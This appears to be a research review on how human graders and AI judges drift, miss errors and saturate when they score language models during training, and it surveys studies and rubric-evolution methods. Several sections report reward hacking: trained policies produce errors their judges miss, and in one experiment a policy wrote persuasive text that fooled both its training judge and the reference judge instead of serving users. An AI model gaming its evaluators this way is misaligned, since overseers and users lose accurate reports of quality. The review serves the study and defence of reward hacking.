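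None of these experiments tested people who grade AI answers, so it is unclear which pattern fits them. Graders of open-ended answers seldom learn whether they were right, since there is often no answer key. Their idea of "error" is therefore more likely to widen or stay the same than to narrow. But Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe also review studies in which people became reluctant to report targets without any feedback, just because they knew targets were rare. Graders who have heard that the newest model hardly ever makes mistakes may likewise miss more of its mistakes. Projects that mix in test questions with known answers, and correct graders after each one, would add the kind of feedback that strengthened this effect in visual search.

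### Criteria that change during grading

Unlike people searching for tumours or guns, graders of open-ended answers often have to work out what they are looking for as they go. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals who build products with language models set up an automatic evaluation. For each of 100 tweets, a model had to name up to three well-known people or things and describe them in a sentence. The participants chose criteria for a good output, gave individual outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and talked through their reasoning for up to 40 minutes. Software selected automatic checks that agreed with their grades.

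The participants discovered many of their criteria only by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. (Shan and Shao's "criterion drift" concerns rubrics rewritten during training.) Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for example, began by rejecting any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

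New criteria make grading harsher, while the change to the proper-noun rule made it more lenient, so the study does not show whether grading became harsher or more lenient overall. The study was also small and qualitative, and the researchers did not measure how much the changes affected the grades.

Two later studies found the same behaviour. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked experts and ordinary users in nutrition and mathematics teaching to write criteria twice, first from the prompt alone and then after reading a model's output. Five language models did the same. The criteria changed in the second stage, when all three groups wrote criteria about features of the output. The experts and users also added criteria in response to errors and gaps, but the language models did not.

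Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, observed 12 practitioners refining a language model's scores for tasks such as ranking job candidates. The participants worked out their criteria gradually as they read, and one asked, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" Shankar worked on both studies, so this is not fully independent confirmation. Chopra and colleagues responded by building a tool that compares the records with one another and derives the criteria from those comparisons, so users do not have to write a complete list at the start.

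### Error or learning?

Levari and colleagues point out that some categories should expand when clear examples become scarce. A shopper who can't find yellow bananas should start to count speckled ones as ripe, but a radiologist who finds no tumours should not start to see them in healthy tissue. Grading AI answers involves both kinds of category. What counts as a false statement should not change during a project, but it may be reasonable to expect more of travel advice once every available model gives good advice.

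Criteria drift looks like learning when a grader notices a requirement that was there all along. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study, rethinking a rule about hashtags, said "it's hard to know until you see it". Participants who wanted to add criteria had seen a kind of failure they had not imagined. Had they thought of the new criterion sooner, they would have graded the earlier outputs differently. Graders can correct this by regrading those outputs, as some participants did. If they apply the new criterion only to later outputs, the labels mix two standards.

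The proper-noun rule is harder to interpret. We can't tell from the grades alone whether the two participants realised that their rule was too strict for the task or lowered it to what the model could manage. Szymanski and colleagues worry about the second possibility, especially when language models write the criteria, because criteria drawn from a flawed answer may allow its flaws. One precaution is to write down the essential criteria before anyone reads an output, and to ask for a reason when someone later relaxes one.

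Grades can also mislead when a grader refuses to change standards. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to match earlier grades. These grades were consistent but no longer reflected what the participant believed, so a judge trained on them would learn a standard that the participant had abandoned.

### Human labels over a long project

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested whether changing human standards could distort a measurement of AI progress. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas in their own field from 0 to 10 in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Six ideas in each round came from a language model. The seventh was a human-written idea that appeared in both rounds without the researchers' knowledge.

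Ratings of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise may have been chance. Individual ratings were much less stable than the average. The reliability coefficient, which would be 1 if everyone repeated their rating exactly, was 0.59. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points to be confident that their opinion had changed. The weights people gave to criteria such as originality and clarity did not change significantly.

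Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI evaluator to match the first-round ratings and used it to choose the AI-written ideas for the second round. Ratings of the AI ideas rose by 0.29 points. But when the researchers subtracted the change in each person's rating of the idea repeated in both rounds, the gain became a loss of 0.16, with a confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45. They conclude that the apparent gain was transient. The repeated idea does give a reason to doubt the gain, but the data can't distinguish a modest improvement from none, because neither the change on the repeated idea nor the corrected change differed reliably from zero.

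The same uncertainty arises when an AI project collects human labels for months. Suppose that at the start, human graders and an AI judge both give 8 to answers of a certain quality. By the tenth month, after reading many better answers, the graders give such answers 7, while the unchanged judge still gives them 8. The judge now looks a point too generous, and a team that retrains it to agree with the new labels will build the graders' shift into it. If the team instead trains a judge on all ten months of labels, the judge may learn to mark down features that are merely typical of recent answers. Anchor-set labels avoid this problem as long as nobody replaces them, but they cover only old answers.

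Zhang and colleagues recommend including repeated items in every round of rating. Each grader should see several, since Zhang and colleagues used only one per person and acknowledge that more would have given better estimates. The repeated items also need to cover a range of quality. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that ratings drifted differently for highly rated and poorly rated ideas, but in Cooper and Yamagishi's tests the weakest systems' scores fell by a point or more while the best systems' scores barely changed. A team that measured drift on weak old answers and applied the same correction to strong new ones would overstate its progress.

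To compare a new policy with an old one, a team can avoid most of this correction by giving the same graders both sets of answers, mixed together and unlabeled. The graders' standard may differ from last year's, but it will be the same for both policies. The team should not record these new scores for the old answers as if they were on the same scale as last year's scores.

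## Does a fixed judge become less accurate as the policy improves?

A fixed judge's accuracy also depends on the answers it grades, even though its standards do not shift the way human graders' do. When researchers give the same judge answers from increasingly strong models, it still recognises most of the correct ones but usually rejects a smaller share of the wrong ones.

### Why stronger models' errors are harder to catch

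In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models each attempt 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, 64 times per problem. All 15 models then judged samples of these answers as correct or incorrect, without seeing the answer key.

A judge's true positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its true negative rate is the share of wrong answers it rejects. True positive rates were mostly above 70% and came close to 100% on the strongest models' answers. True negative rates fell sharply as the models writing the answers got stronger. In mathematics, for example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern in all three subjects.

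Strong models might fail mainly on harder problems, where any judge would struggle. To reduce this effect, Zhou and colleagues calculated true negative rates only on problems that all 15 models had got wrong at least once, using one wrong answer per model for each problem. They also found no consistent relationship between a problem's difficulty and how well judges rejected wrong answers to it. Difficulty mainly affected whether judges accepted correct answers.

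Their explanation is that strong models make fewer obvious errors. They had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, search 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers. The stronger the model, the fewer of its wrong answers had such flaws. A strong model might overlook a case early in a solution and then reason consistently from there, so a judge looking for contradictions would find none.

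Mislabelled answers could account for part of the fall. If the answer-checking software sometimes marks correct answers as wrong, these answers make up a larger share of a model's apparent errors when the model makes few real ones. Correctly accepting them lowers a judge's measured true negative rate. Zhou and colleagues rechecked apparent errors with other software and two language models, which should have removed most of the mislabelled answers.

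Models that were better at solving problems were generally better judges, but even judges that reasoned at length before deciding rejected fewer errors from stronger models than from weaker ones. When strong models wrote the answers, filtering them with GPT-4o improved accuracy little more than filtering them with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, found a similar pattern in harder mathematics. They collected 200 solutions to 80 recent competition problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Human experts spent more than 500 hours grading the solutions' 1,860 steps, and counted a step as correct only if it was properly justified and did not depend on an earlier mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the three, with only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely correct. All three models, when used as judges, caught Claude Sonnet 4's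 errors most easily.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were harder to catch than GPT-5's, however, even though GPT-5 produced more fully correct solutions. Something other than a model's strength must also affect how hard its errors are to catch, but three models are too few to show what. One possible factor is that judges can be especially lenient toward their own errors, as *Verification Mirage* (2026) found with questions about medical images.

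The 29 judges that Pandit and colleagues tested differed greatly in accuracy. On individual steps, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) of 87%. GPT-4.1 scored 56%, barely better than the 50% that a judge would get by accepting everything. It accepted about 98% of the correct steps but rejected only about 14% of the wrong ones, as inferred from its published scores. Other weak judges failed in the same way. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single input and then treated it as true in general, and the judge Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step.

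Both studies compared different models at a single point in time instead of following one policy through training. They therefore show what could happen to a fixed judge as a policy improves, but not how quickly it happens or whether it always does.

### How missed errors distort the measured gain

If a policy gives correct answers with probability a, the share of all its answers that the judge accepts is

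accepted share = a × TPR + (1 − a) × (1 − TNR)

TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. The first product counts the correct answers the judge accepts, and the second counts the wrong ones. In this invented example, the judge stays the same while the policy improves and its remaining errors become harder to detect.

| | Early policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 70% |
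| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| True negative rate | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Correct and accepted | 45% | 66.5% |
| Wrong but accepted | 10% | 18% |
| Total accepted | 55% | 84.5% |
| Wrong share of accepted answers | 18% | 21% |

The acceptance rate rises by 29.5 points, although accuracy rises by only 20.

If the two rates had stayed at 0.90 and 0.80, the judge would have accepted 69% of the later policy's answers, and the measured gain would have been 14 points, less than the true gain. An imperfect judge therefore understates progress when its error rates stay constant, and this one overstates it only because its rates changed. Of the 15.5 points added by the change in rates, 3.5 come from accepting more of the correct answers and 12 from accepting more of the wrong ones.

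The later policy makes fewer errors overall, but a slightly larger share of its accepted answers are wrong. If the judge's error rates had stayed constant, that share would have halved, from 18% to 9%.

The reward also becomes a weaker guide for training. If the judge gives 1 point for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, a correct answer from the early policy earns 0.70 points more on average than a wrong one (0.90 − 0.20). For the later policy, the difference is only 0.35 (0.95 − 0.60). Training still favours correct answers, but the judge rewards most of the later policy's wrong ones.

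There is a limit to how far the acceptance rate can exceed the true accuracy. Chenyu Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a separate study from *Variation in Verification*, writes the gap as

accepted share − a = (1 − a) × (1 − TNR) − a × (1 − TPR)

The gap cannexceed 1 − a, the share of wrong answers. In the example, it grows from 5 points to 14.5, and the limit for the later policy is 30. If a policy is right 98% of the time, even a judge that accepts everything overstates the policy's accuracy by only 2 points. That judge would be useless for removing the last errors, though its average score would be nearly right.

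### Judges trained on older models' answers

Many developers train judge models on answers from whatever models exist at the time. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, tested how well such judges grade answers from later models. They used difficult mathematics problems, with weak models that solved about 25% of the problems per attempt and strong models that solved about 45%.

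Each pairwise judge saw one correct and one wrong answer from the same model and had to pick the correct one. Singh and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted the judge as right only if it picked the correct answer both times, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

They trained each judge on answers from either the weak or the strong models. Acc_strong(J_weak), for example, is the accuracy on strong models' answers of a judge trained on weak models' answers. Their two main measures are

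FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak)

FutureProof is the change in an old judge's accuracy when it moves from weak to strong answers, and a negative value means that it does worse. RefreshAdvantage is how much better a judge does on strong answers if its training used strong answers too. A third measure, BackCompatibility, compares the two judges on weak answers:

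BackCompatibility = Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

Singh and colleagues used three base models and three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a judge to imitate good judgments, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favour good judgments over bad ones. The third method combines the two. The accuracies they report for questions the judges had not seen in training give these differences, in percentage points:

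| Judge | Training | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage | BackCompatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | −4.2 | 0.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | −5.5 | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | −3.2 | 4.0 | −0.9 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | −4.0 | 2.0 | −3.3 |
| Ministral-8B | DPO | −1.6 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Ministral-8B | Both | −3.5 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | −0.9 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | −3.2 | 4.4 | −2.3 |
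| Mistral-24B | Both | −6.2 | 5.9 | −2.9 |

Every judge trained on weak answers did worse on strong ones, by 3.6 points on average. The same three models also did worse on strong answers before any training as judges, by 3.5 points on average, so most of the drop seems to come from the answers themselves rather than from outdated training data. Some of the drop may also come from the strong models' questions, which may be harder because Singh and colleagues kept a question for a given model only if that model had answered it both correctly and incorrectly.

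Training on strong answers still helped in all nine cases, by 4.1 points on average, though the gains from SFT alone were small. Performance on older answers fell by 1.1 points on average, but three of the nine judges improved on them.

A cheaper option is to train the existing judge further on strong answers. Singh and colleagues tried this with the DPO judges and concluded that it gave a better balance between old and new answers. The gap between each judge's accuracy on weak and strong answers shrank from between 1.6 and 5.5 points to between 0.4 and 2.9, partly because two of the three judges got worse on weak answers. On strong answers, all three remained about 4 points behind judges trained on strong answers from the start.

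New questions can reduce a fixed judge's accuracy more than stronger answers do. The Mistral-24B judge trained with DPO on weak answers scored 77% on weak models' new answers to its training questions and 69% on questions it had never seen. A judge used in a long training run may therefore lose accuracy when developers add new kinds of request, even if the policy has barely changed.

### Training that selects for missed errors

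The studies by Zhou et al. and Singh et al. used answers from models that had not been trained to satisfy the judges under test. The stronger models' errors were harder to catch because they were different from those of weaker models. During training with AI feedback, errors also become harder to catch because the policy earns a reward whenever the judge accepts a wrong answer, which makes the errors that this particular judge misses more common.

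Suppose that half of a policy's wrong answers contain a miscalculation, which the judge accepts 10% of the time, and the other half overlook a special case, which it accepts 50% of the time. The judge then accepts 30% of all wrong answers, and five out of six of the ones it accepts overlook a special case. Training makes the kinds of answers the judge accepts more likely. If all the policy's errors are eventually of this second kind, the judge will accept 50% of its wrong answers, even though the policy makes as many errors as before and neither type has become harder to detect.

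*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyses a similar selection effect in systems that check an answer several times and keep it only if it passes every check. The errors that survive the early checks are the ones the judge tends to miss, so later checks catch a smaller share of them. In the example above, the judge would accept 30% of wrong answers on the first check but 43% of the survivors on the second. In one of Han's calculations, 4.7% of the answers that passed five checks were wrong, about 20 times the share predicted by a formula that ignores this effect. Han concludes that developers must measure a judge on the errors of the model it will check, because a judge that does well on other errors may do badly on those.

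Chenyu Zhou's experiments separate the effect of selection from the effect of a more capable policy. Qwen3 models answered grade-school mathematics problems in a format that kept them from reasoning step by step, so they were usually wrong. Each model trained on its own verdicts about its answers. Zhou then used a frozen copy of each original model to judge the wrong answers from before and after training. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion-parameter one.

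On the full test set, the 4-billion-parameter model stayed at about 20% correct while the share of answers its judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, so a more capable policy cannot explain the rise. When Chenyu Zhou rewarded answers for matching the answer key instead of for the judge's approval, the judge's acceptance rate hardly moved and accuracy rose by 3 points. The judge's reward must therefore have caused the increase in accepted errors. But because accuracy rose so little, the comparison can't show whether a much better policy would also make errors that are harder to detect.

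Other judges were also more likely to accept the errors that training had favoured. Llama-3.1-8B, which took no part in the training, accepted 48% of the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers before training and 57% afterwards. For the larger Qwen3-14B, the share rose from 57% to 77%. A different judge can therefore catch some errors that the training judge misses, but judges share many weaknesses.

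Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 policies with frozen judges. The task was again grade-school mathematics, and the judges did not see the correct answers. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted started between 16% and 56% and ended between 47% and 99%. No combination improved the policy's accuracy on test problems by more than 4 points, averaged over repeated runs.

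Larger judges from the same family lost less accuracy, but all of them lost some. The table gives the share of wrong answers that three Qwen2.5 judges accepted at the start of training and late in training.

| Judge's parameters | 0.5-billion policy | 1.5-billion policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% → 99% | 56% → 98% |
| 3 billion | 27% → 86% | 36% → 78% |
| 7 billion | 16% → 47% | 22% → 54% |

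Across all 12 combinations, judges that were more accurate at the start generally ended up accepting fewer wrong answers (rank correlation −0.69, 95% confidence interval −0.94 to −0.14). Wang could not tell whether this depended on the judge's own accuracy or on how much more capable it was than the policy.

When Wang rewarded true correctness in a control run, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, which showed that the training method could work with a better reward. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could have been chance, so the judge may not have caused that policy's lack of progress.

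Some of the accepted errors were obvious. In one answer, the policy correctly calculated that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. Zhou and colleagues would count this as a surface error, the kind that becomes rarer as models improve. Training with a judge can preserve such errors if the judge misses them.

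These experiments probably show the worst effects of selection. Wang's judges answered only yes or no, without reasoning first, and Chenyu Zhou deliberately kept the policies' accuracy low. When Chenyu Zhou let the policies reason step by step, their answers were correct about 80% of the time, and the gap between acceptance rate and accuracy was much smaller.

A faulty reward does not always get worse during training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable automatic checkers, describes an experiment in which tests for short programs let some wrong programs pass. This inflated the reward, but the number of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 training steps. Training can reinforce such errors only if the policy can learn to produce them reliably, and here it apparently could not. Some calibrated rewards have also stayed accurate during training.

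The same review reports that judges with accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than it started, while judges with accuracy of at least 92% improved it. These figures are a rough guide at best, because a judge's accuracy may fall during training.

### Reasoning judges as rewards

Letting a judge reason before it gives a score may help it catch more errors. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general user requests, which have no answer key. Their reference judge, OpenAI's large open model gpt-oss-120b, scored a collection of answers on a scale from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to give a score directly, while the reasoning judges also learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning.

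Each of these judges then stayed fixed while providing the rewards to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The reference judge took no direct part in this training, but it periodically scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out requests. When the training judge's scores rose, they could therefore be compared with the reference judge's scores, which they were supposed to predict.

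The training judges' scores approached the maximum of 9 with both non-reasoning and reasoning judges. With non-reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores improved for a while and then fell, which indicates that the policies had learned to raise their reward without improving their answers, known as reward hacking. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. With reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores kept rising, slowly at first and then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

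Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from one of the policies and found that it consistently misled the judge, although the scores alone would suggest that reasoning judges had solved the problem. The policy wrote text that persuaded the judge that its answers were appropriate, rather than doing what users asked. It also fooled the reference judge, even after the researchers changed that judge's instructions to warn against this behaviour.

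The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1. In creative writing, it beat the benchmark's comparison model about 90% of the time. Agreement between several judges was therefore poor evidence that its answers were good. The other two policies did not do as well there, so not every policy learns a strategy that works this well across judges.

Imitating the reference judge's reasoning seems to have mattered. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges on the reference judge's scores alone, the reference judge's scores for policies trained with those judges fell, as they had with non-reasoning judges. Imitation may have made the training judges harder to exploit in simple ways, so that policies could earn high rewards only through strategies that also worked on the reference judge. It may also have passed on the reference judge's weaknesses.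 The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

Policies trained with judges that wrote about 980 tokens (words or parts of words) before scoring also got higher ratings from the reference judge than policies trained with judges that wrote about 40 or 200. Misleading answers could earn high ratings from the reference judge, so this result does not show that the policies served users better.

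Testing the judges beforehand would not have predicted these outcomes. Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the reference judge on a fixed set of answers from other models, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 0.89. A non-reasoning judge that also received a rubric for each request scored 0.90, yet policies trained with it ended up reward hacking, which the reference judge detected. The fixed set contained no answers from a policy trained against the judge for hundreds of steps.

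## When do scores stop separating good answers from better ones, and does raising the criteria help?

The training judges in Liu and colleagues' experiments ended up giving scores close to the maximum of 9, which left little room to reward further improvement. Developers can respond with a finer scale or harder criteria. Harder criteria often separate the answers again, but they also change what a score means.

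### How tied scores affect training

GRPO converts the scores for a group of answers into advantages, which determine how strongly training encourages or discourages each answer:

A_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here r_i is the score of answer i, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If all eight answers score 5, every advantage is zero.

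If seven answers score 5 and one scores 4, the mean is 4.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The 5s get an advantage of about +0.38 and the 4 gets about −2.65, the lowest value possible in a group of eight. Replacing the 4 with a 4.9 would give almost exactly the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small gaps.

Nearly saturated groups are therefore very sensitive to a judge's mistakes. In a group with scores of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, a judge that wrongly lowers one of the 4s to a 3 reduces that answer's advantage from 0.82 to 0.11. In a group of eight 5s, wrongly lowering one score to a 4 reduces that answer's advantage from 0 to −2.65, and the whole training signal comes from the mistake.

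Suppose every answer deserves a 5 and the judge gives a 4 by mistake 5% of the time. About a third of the groups will contain at least one mistake. If the mistakes are random, their effects mostly cancel out over many groups, though they make training noisier. If the judge consistently marks down something harmless, such as an unusual but correct notation, the policy will learn to avoid it.

### A judge that gave 573 of 600 plans full marks

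Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, report an extreme case of saturation. They trained a policy to write plans for programming problems. A second model, which did not change, turned each plan into a program, and automatic tests checked the program. The reward was

reward = 0.5 × test result + 0.5 × quality × uplift

The test result is 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. Quality is a score from 0 to 1 for the plan itself, and uplift is how much the plan raises the second model's success rate compared with no plan.

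In one version of the experiment, a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, graded the plans against a rubric. It gave the top score of 1 to 573 of the 600 logged plans, and its mean score was 0.99. Because the quality score was almost always 1, a clear plan and a sloppy one usually earned the same reward if they had the same uplift and test result.

In another version, the quality score came from a reward model trained on 6,000 mathematics and programming problems. Each problem had one sound piece of reasoning and several copies with a planted flaw, such as a missed special case or the wrong algorithm. The reward model learned to score the sound reasoning above the flawed reasoning for the same problem, which is the kind of comparison that GRPO needs. On new mathematics problems, it did so in 99% of pairs, with average scores of 0.93 for sound reasoning and 0.27 for flawed reasoning.

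| Reward used in training | Programs that passed the benchmark tests |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 50.5% |
| Test results only | 52.3% |
| With the general-purpose judge's quality score | 51.5% |
| With the trained reward model's quality score | 54.9% |

Adding the saturated judge gave slightly worse results than training on test results alone, though the difference could be chance. The trained reward model did better, but its training had also included many examples of typical errors, so its advantage may not come only from spreading the scores out. Well-separated scores alone were not enough, since the pass rate was again about 51.5% when Han and colleagues added the trained model's quality score without multiplying it by uplift.

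The saturation probably reflects a lenient judge more than excellent plans. About half of the programs failed the benchmark tests. A good plan can lead to a faulty program, but it is unlikely that 95% of the plans were flawless. The single reported figure covers all 600 plans, so it does not show whether saturation grew worse as the policy improved.

### Does a finer scale help?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested whether finer scores produce better policies. They trained two small policies on medical and scientific questions, each with its own list of criteria. For each criterion, the judge either marked it true or false or rated the answer from 0 to 10.

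They measured separation in two ways. The tie rate is the share of answer pairs within a group that have equal rewards. In their example, six of a group's eight answers get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, so 15 of the 28 pairs (54%) are tied. The uniformity rate is the share of groups in which all eight rewards are equal, so it counts only groups that provide no training signal for the policy.

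Ratings reduced the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and the uniformity rate in seven of them. It was less clear whether they improved the policies. A stronger model that took no part in training scored the finished policies, and those trained with ratings did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, which could easily be chance. With GPT-OSS-20B, the larger of the two training judges, the policies trained with ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, by 0.005 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the smaller judge, they scored higher in only three of eight.

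GPT-OSS-20B's ratings were also less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts: they agreed less often with a majority vote of three stronger models in all four settings. A slightly less accurate judge that separates the answers may therefore train a policy better than a more accurate one that leaves them tied. The ratings were also more repeatable in most settings, which could account for part of the gain.

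Separation does not explain every difference between judging methods. The researchers also had judges write comments before the verdict, after it or not at all. Policies did best in 12 of 16 comparisons when the judge gave its verdict before commenting, but none of these formats consistently improved separation. The researchers suggest that a weak judge's faulty comment can bias its verdict when the comment comes first.

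### Why answers tie

A finer scale will not help much if the criteria ignore the differences between the answers. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvoRS* that scores can vary little either because the criteria are too generic or because the scoring method gives different answers similar scores. The first problem requires more specific criteria and the second a different scoring method.

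In one example from Li and colleagues, an answer contains unsupported statistics. If the judge grades on a continuous scale, adding a criterion about evidence may still leave the answer's score high, whereas a penalty for unsupported statistics would target the fault directly. Penalties can also be too harsh, and checklists can give too little information, so the researchers combine several scoring methods and revise the combination during training.

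The answers may also tie because they really are alike, in which case equal scores are correct. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduce RACE, a training method that tries to distinguish this case from a weak rubric. They first studied a simpler method, in which one model alternates on a fixed schedule between training as the policy and training to write rubrics. These regular changes to the rubrics did not prevent saturation. In periodic checks on 100 fixed prompts, the share of answer groups with identical scores was between 27% and 32% up to step 800 and reached 44% at step 1,000. The model's average benchmark score rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 between steps 500 and 1,000.

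### RACE: changing the rubrics when scores saturate

RACE changes the rubrics in response to saturation rather than on a schedule. Qwen3-8B writes both the answers and the rubrics. In the policy phase, it writes one rubric and eight answers for each of 64 prompts, and a smaller frozen model, Qwen3-1.7B, scores the answers using that rubric.

RACE then filters the groups used for training. It initially sets a group aside if the standard deviation of its scores is at most 0.03 or if at least 70% of its pairs are tied. In the earlier example of seven 5s and one 4, 21 of the 28 pairs (75%) are tied, so RACE would set that group aside and one questionable score would not determine the update. If the answers in such a group have similar wording and meaning, RACE leaves the group out. Otherwise, it attributes the lack of separation to the rubric and stores the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring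 answers for the next rubric phase.

To decide when that phase should start, RACE tracks the share of saturated groups, meaning those with a high average score and a standard deviation of at most 0.06. The share varies from batch to batch, so RACE smooths it:

smoothed share = α × current share + (1 − α) × previous smoothed share

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the newest batch gets. The rubric phase starts when the smoothed share reaches a threshold, initially 40%. For example, if α were 0.2 and half the groups were saturated at every step, the smoothed share would rise from 10% after the first step to 42% after the eighth, starting the rubric phase.

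In the rubric phase, the model writes eight candidate rubrics for each stored prompt. The frozen judge scores the two stored answers under each rubric. If a rubric keeps the answers in their original order, its reward increases with the gap between their scores, up to a limit. If it reverses the order, its reward is negative. Once the average reward stops rising, RACE returns to training the policy.

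The rubric phase uses no outside evidence about which answer is better, so it can only sharpen a preference already present in the old rubric's scores. If that preference came from a scoring mistake, the new rubric will repeat the mistake. If the two scores were equal, a tie-breaking rule picks the "better" answer arbitrarily. Near ties made up about 5% of the cases that Chen and colleagues examined.

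The policy phases averaged 27.0 steps in the first half of training and 21.4 in the second. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy saturated sooner as it improved. RACE adjusts the 40% threshold to move phases towards a target of 25 steps, which could explain a fall from 27 to 25. But the adjustment lengthens phases shorter than 25 steps, so the fall to 21.4 suggests that the policy was saturating sooner.

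The rubrics became more specific. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the fixed-schedule method's rubric required "the correct maximum-area value", while RACE's required 144 square units and an explanation of why the best shape is a square. A specific rubric is easier for a small judge to apply. It is also riskier, because the model that writes the rubric also answers the question, and a wrong value in the rubric would penalise correct answers.

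RACE stopped saturation from growing but did not remove it. All eight scores were identical in 24% of groups early in training and 22% at the end, while the average standard deviation within groups fell from 0.073 to 0.064. In 95.5% of the groups with identical scores, every answer scored at least 0.8, so the ties came almost entirely from rubrics that all the answers satisfied.

After 500 policy updates, the model averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for the fixed-schedule method. When Chen and colleagues kept RACE's filtering but returned to fixed phases, the average was also 71.3, which suggests that the timing of the changes matters. As in Liu and colleagues' experiments, scores on a fixed test were a poor measure of how useful a judge was in training. A conventional reward model scored 86.4 on RewardBench2, which tests how well judges pick the better answer, while RACE's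 rubrics scored 49.2. But the policy trained with the reward model averaged only 63.5 on the eight benchmarks.

### Drawing new criteria from current answers

In November 2025, Rulin Shao, Akari Asai and colleagues released DR Tulu, a model trained to research questions and write long answers. Its training uses grading criteria drawn from the model's own current answers. GPT-4.1 takes several answers to the same question, along with the existing criteria, and generates new criteria. The system keeps a pool of criteria and removes those that no longer separate the answers.

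*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to writing video scripts. For each request, GPT-5.4 compares eight current scripts and writes one to five new criteria. The judge then scores all eight scripts on the original criteria, the new ones and the pool of criteria kept from earlier rounds. The system drops any new or pooled criterion on which all the scripts scored the same. Of the rest, it keeps up to five whose scores have the largest standard deviations and uses them the next time the request comes up. It never removes the original criteria.

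This rule keeps criteria that separate the answers, even if they don't separate them by quality. A criterion that the judge applies erratically will also have a large standard deviation. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *EvoRubric* that a criterion can separate answers while imposing a requirement that the question doesn't support.

They designed their method, EvoRubric, to prevent this. One model learns both to answer questions and to write criteria. It earns a reward for criteria that separate the current answers, and another if those criteria rank the answers much as its other sets of criteria do. A frozen copy of the model from before training rejects criteria that contain errors, duplicate others or make unsupported demands. For a question about storing insulin, the original rubric covered general storage conditions. Differences between the answers led to new criteria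 about how long particular formulations last and how to handle particular devices.

The check greatly reduced the share of invalid criteria. Three annotators with experience of medical rubrics reviewed the criteria left at the end of training for 20 medical prompts. They judged 8 of 157 criteria (5.1%) invalid with the check and 75 of 192 (39.1%) invalid without it. Of those 75, 30 conflicted with medical facts.

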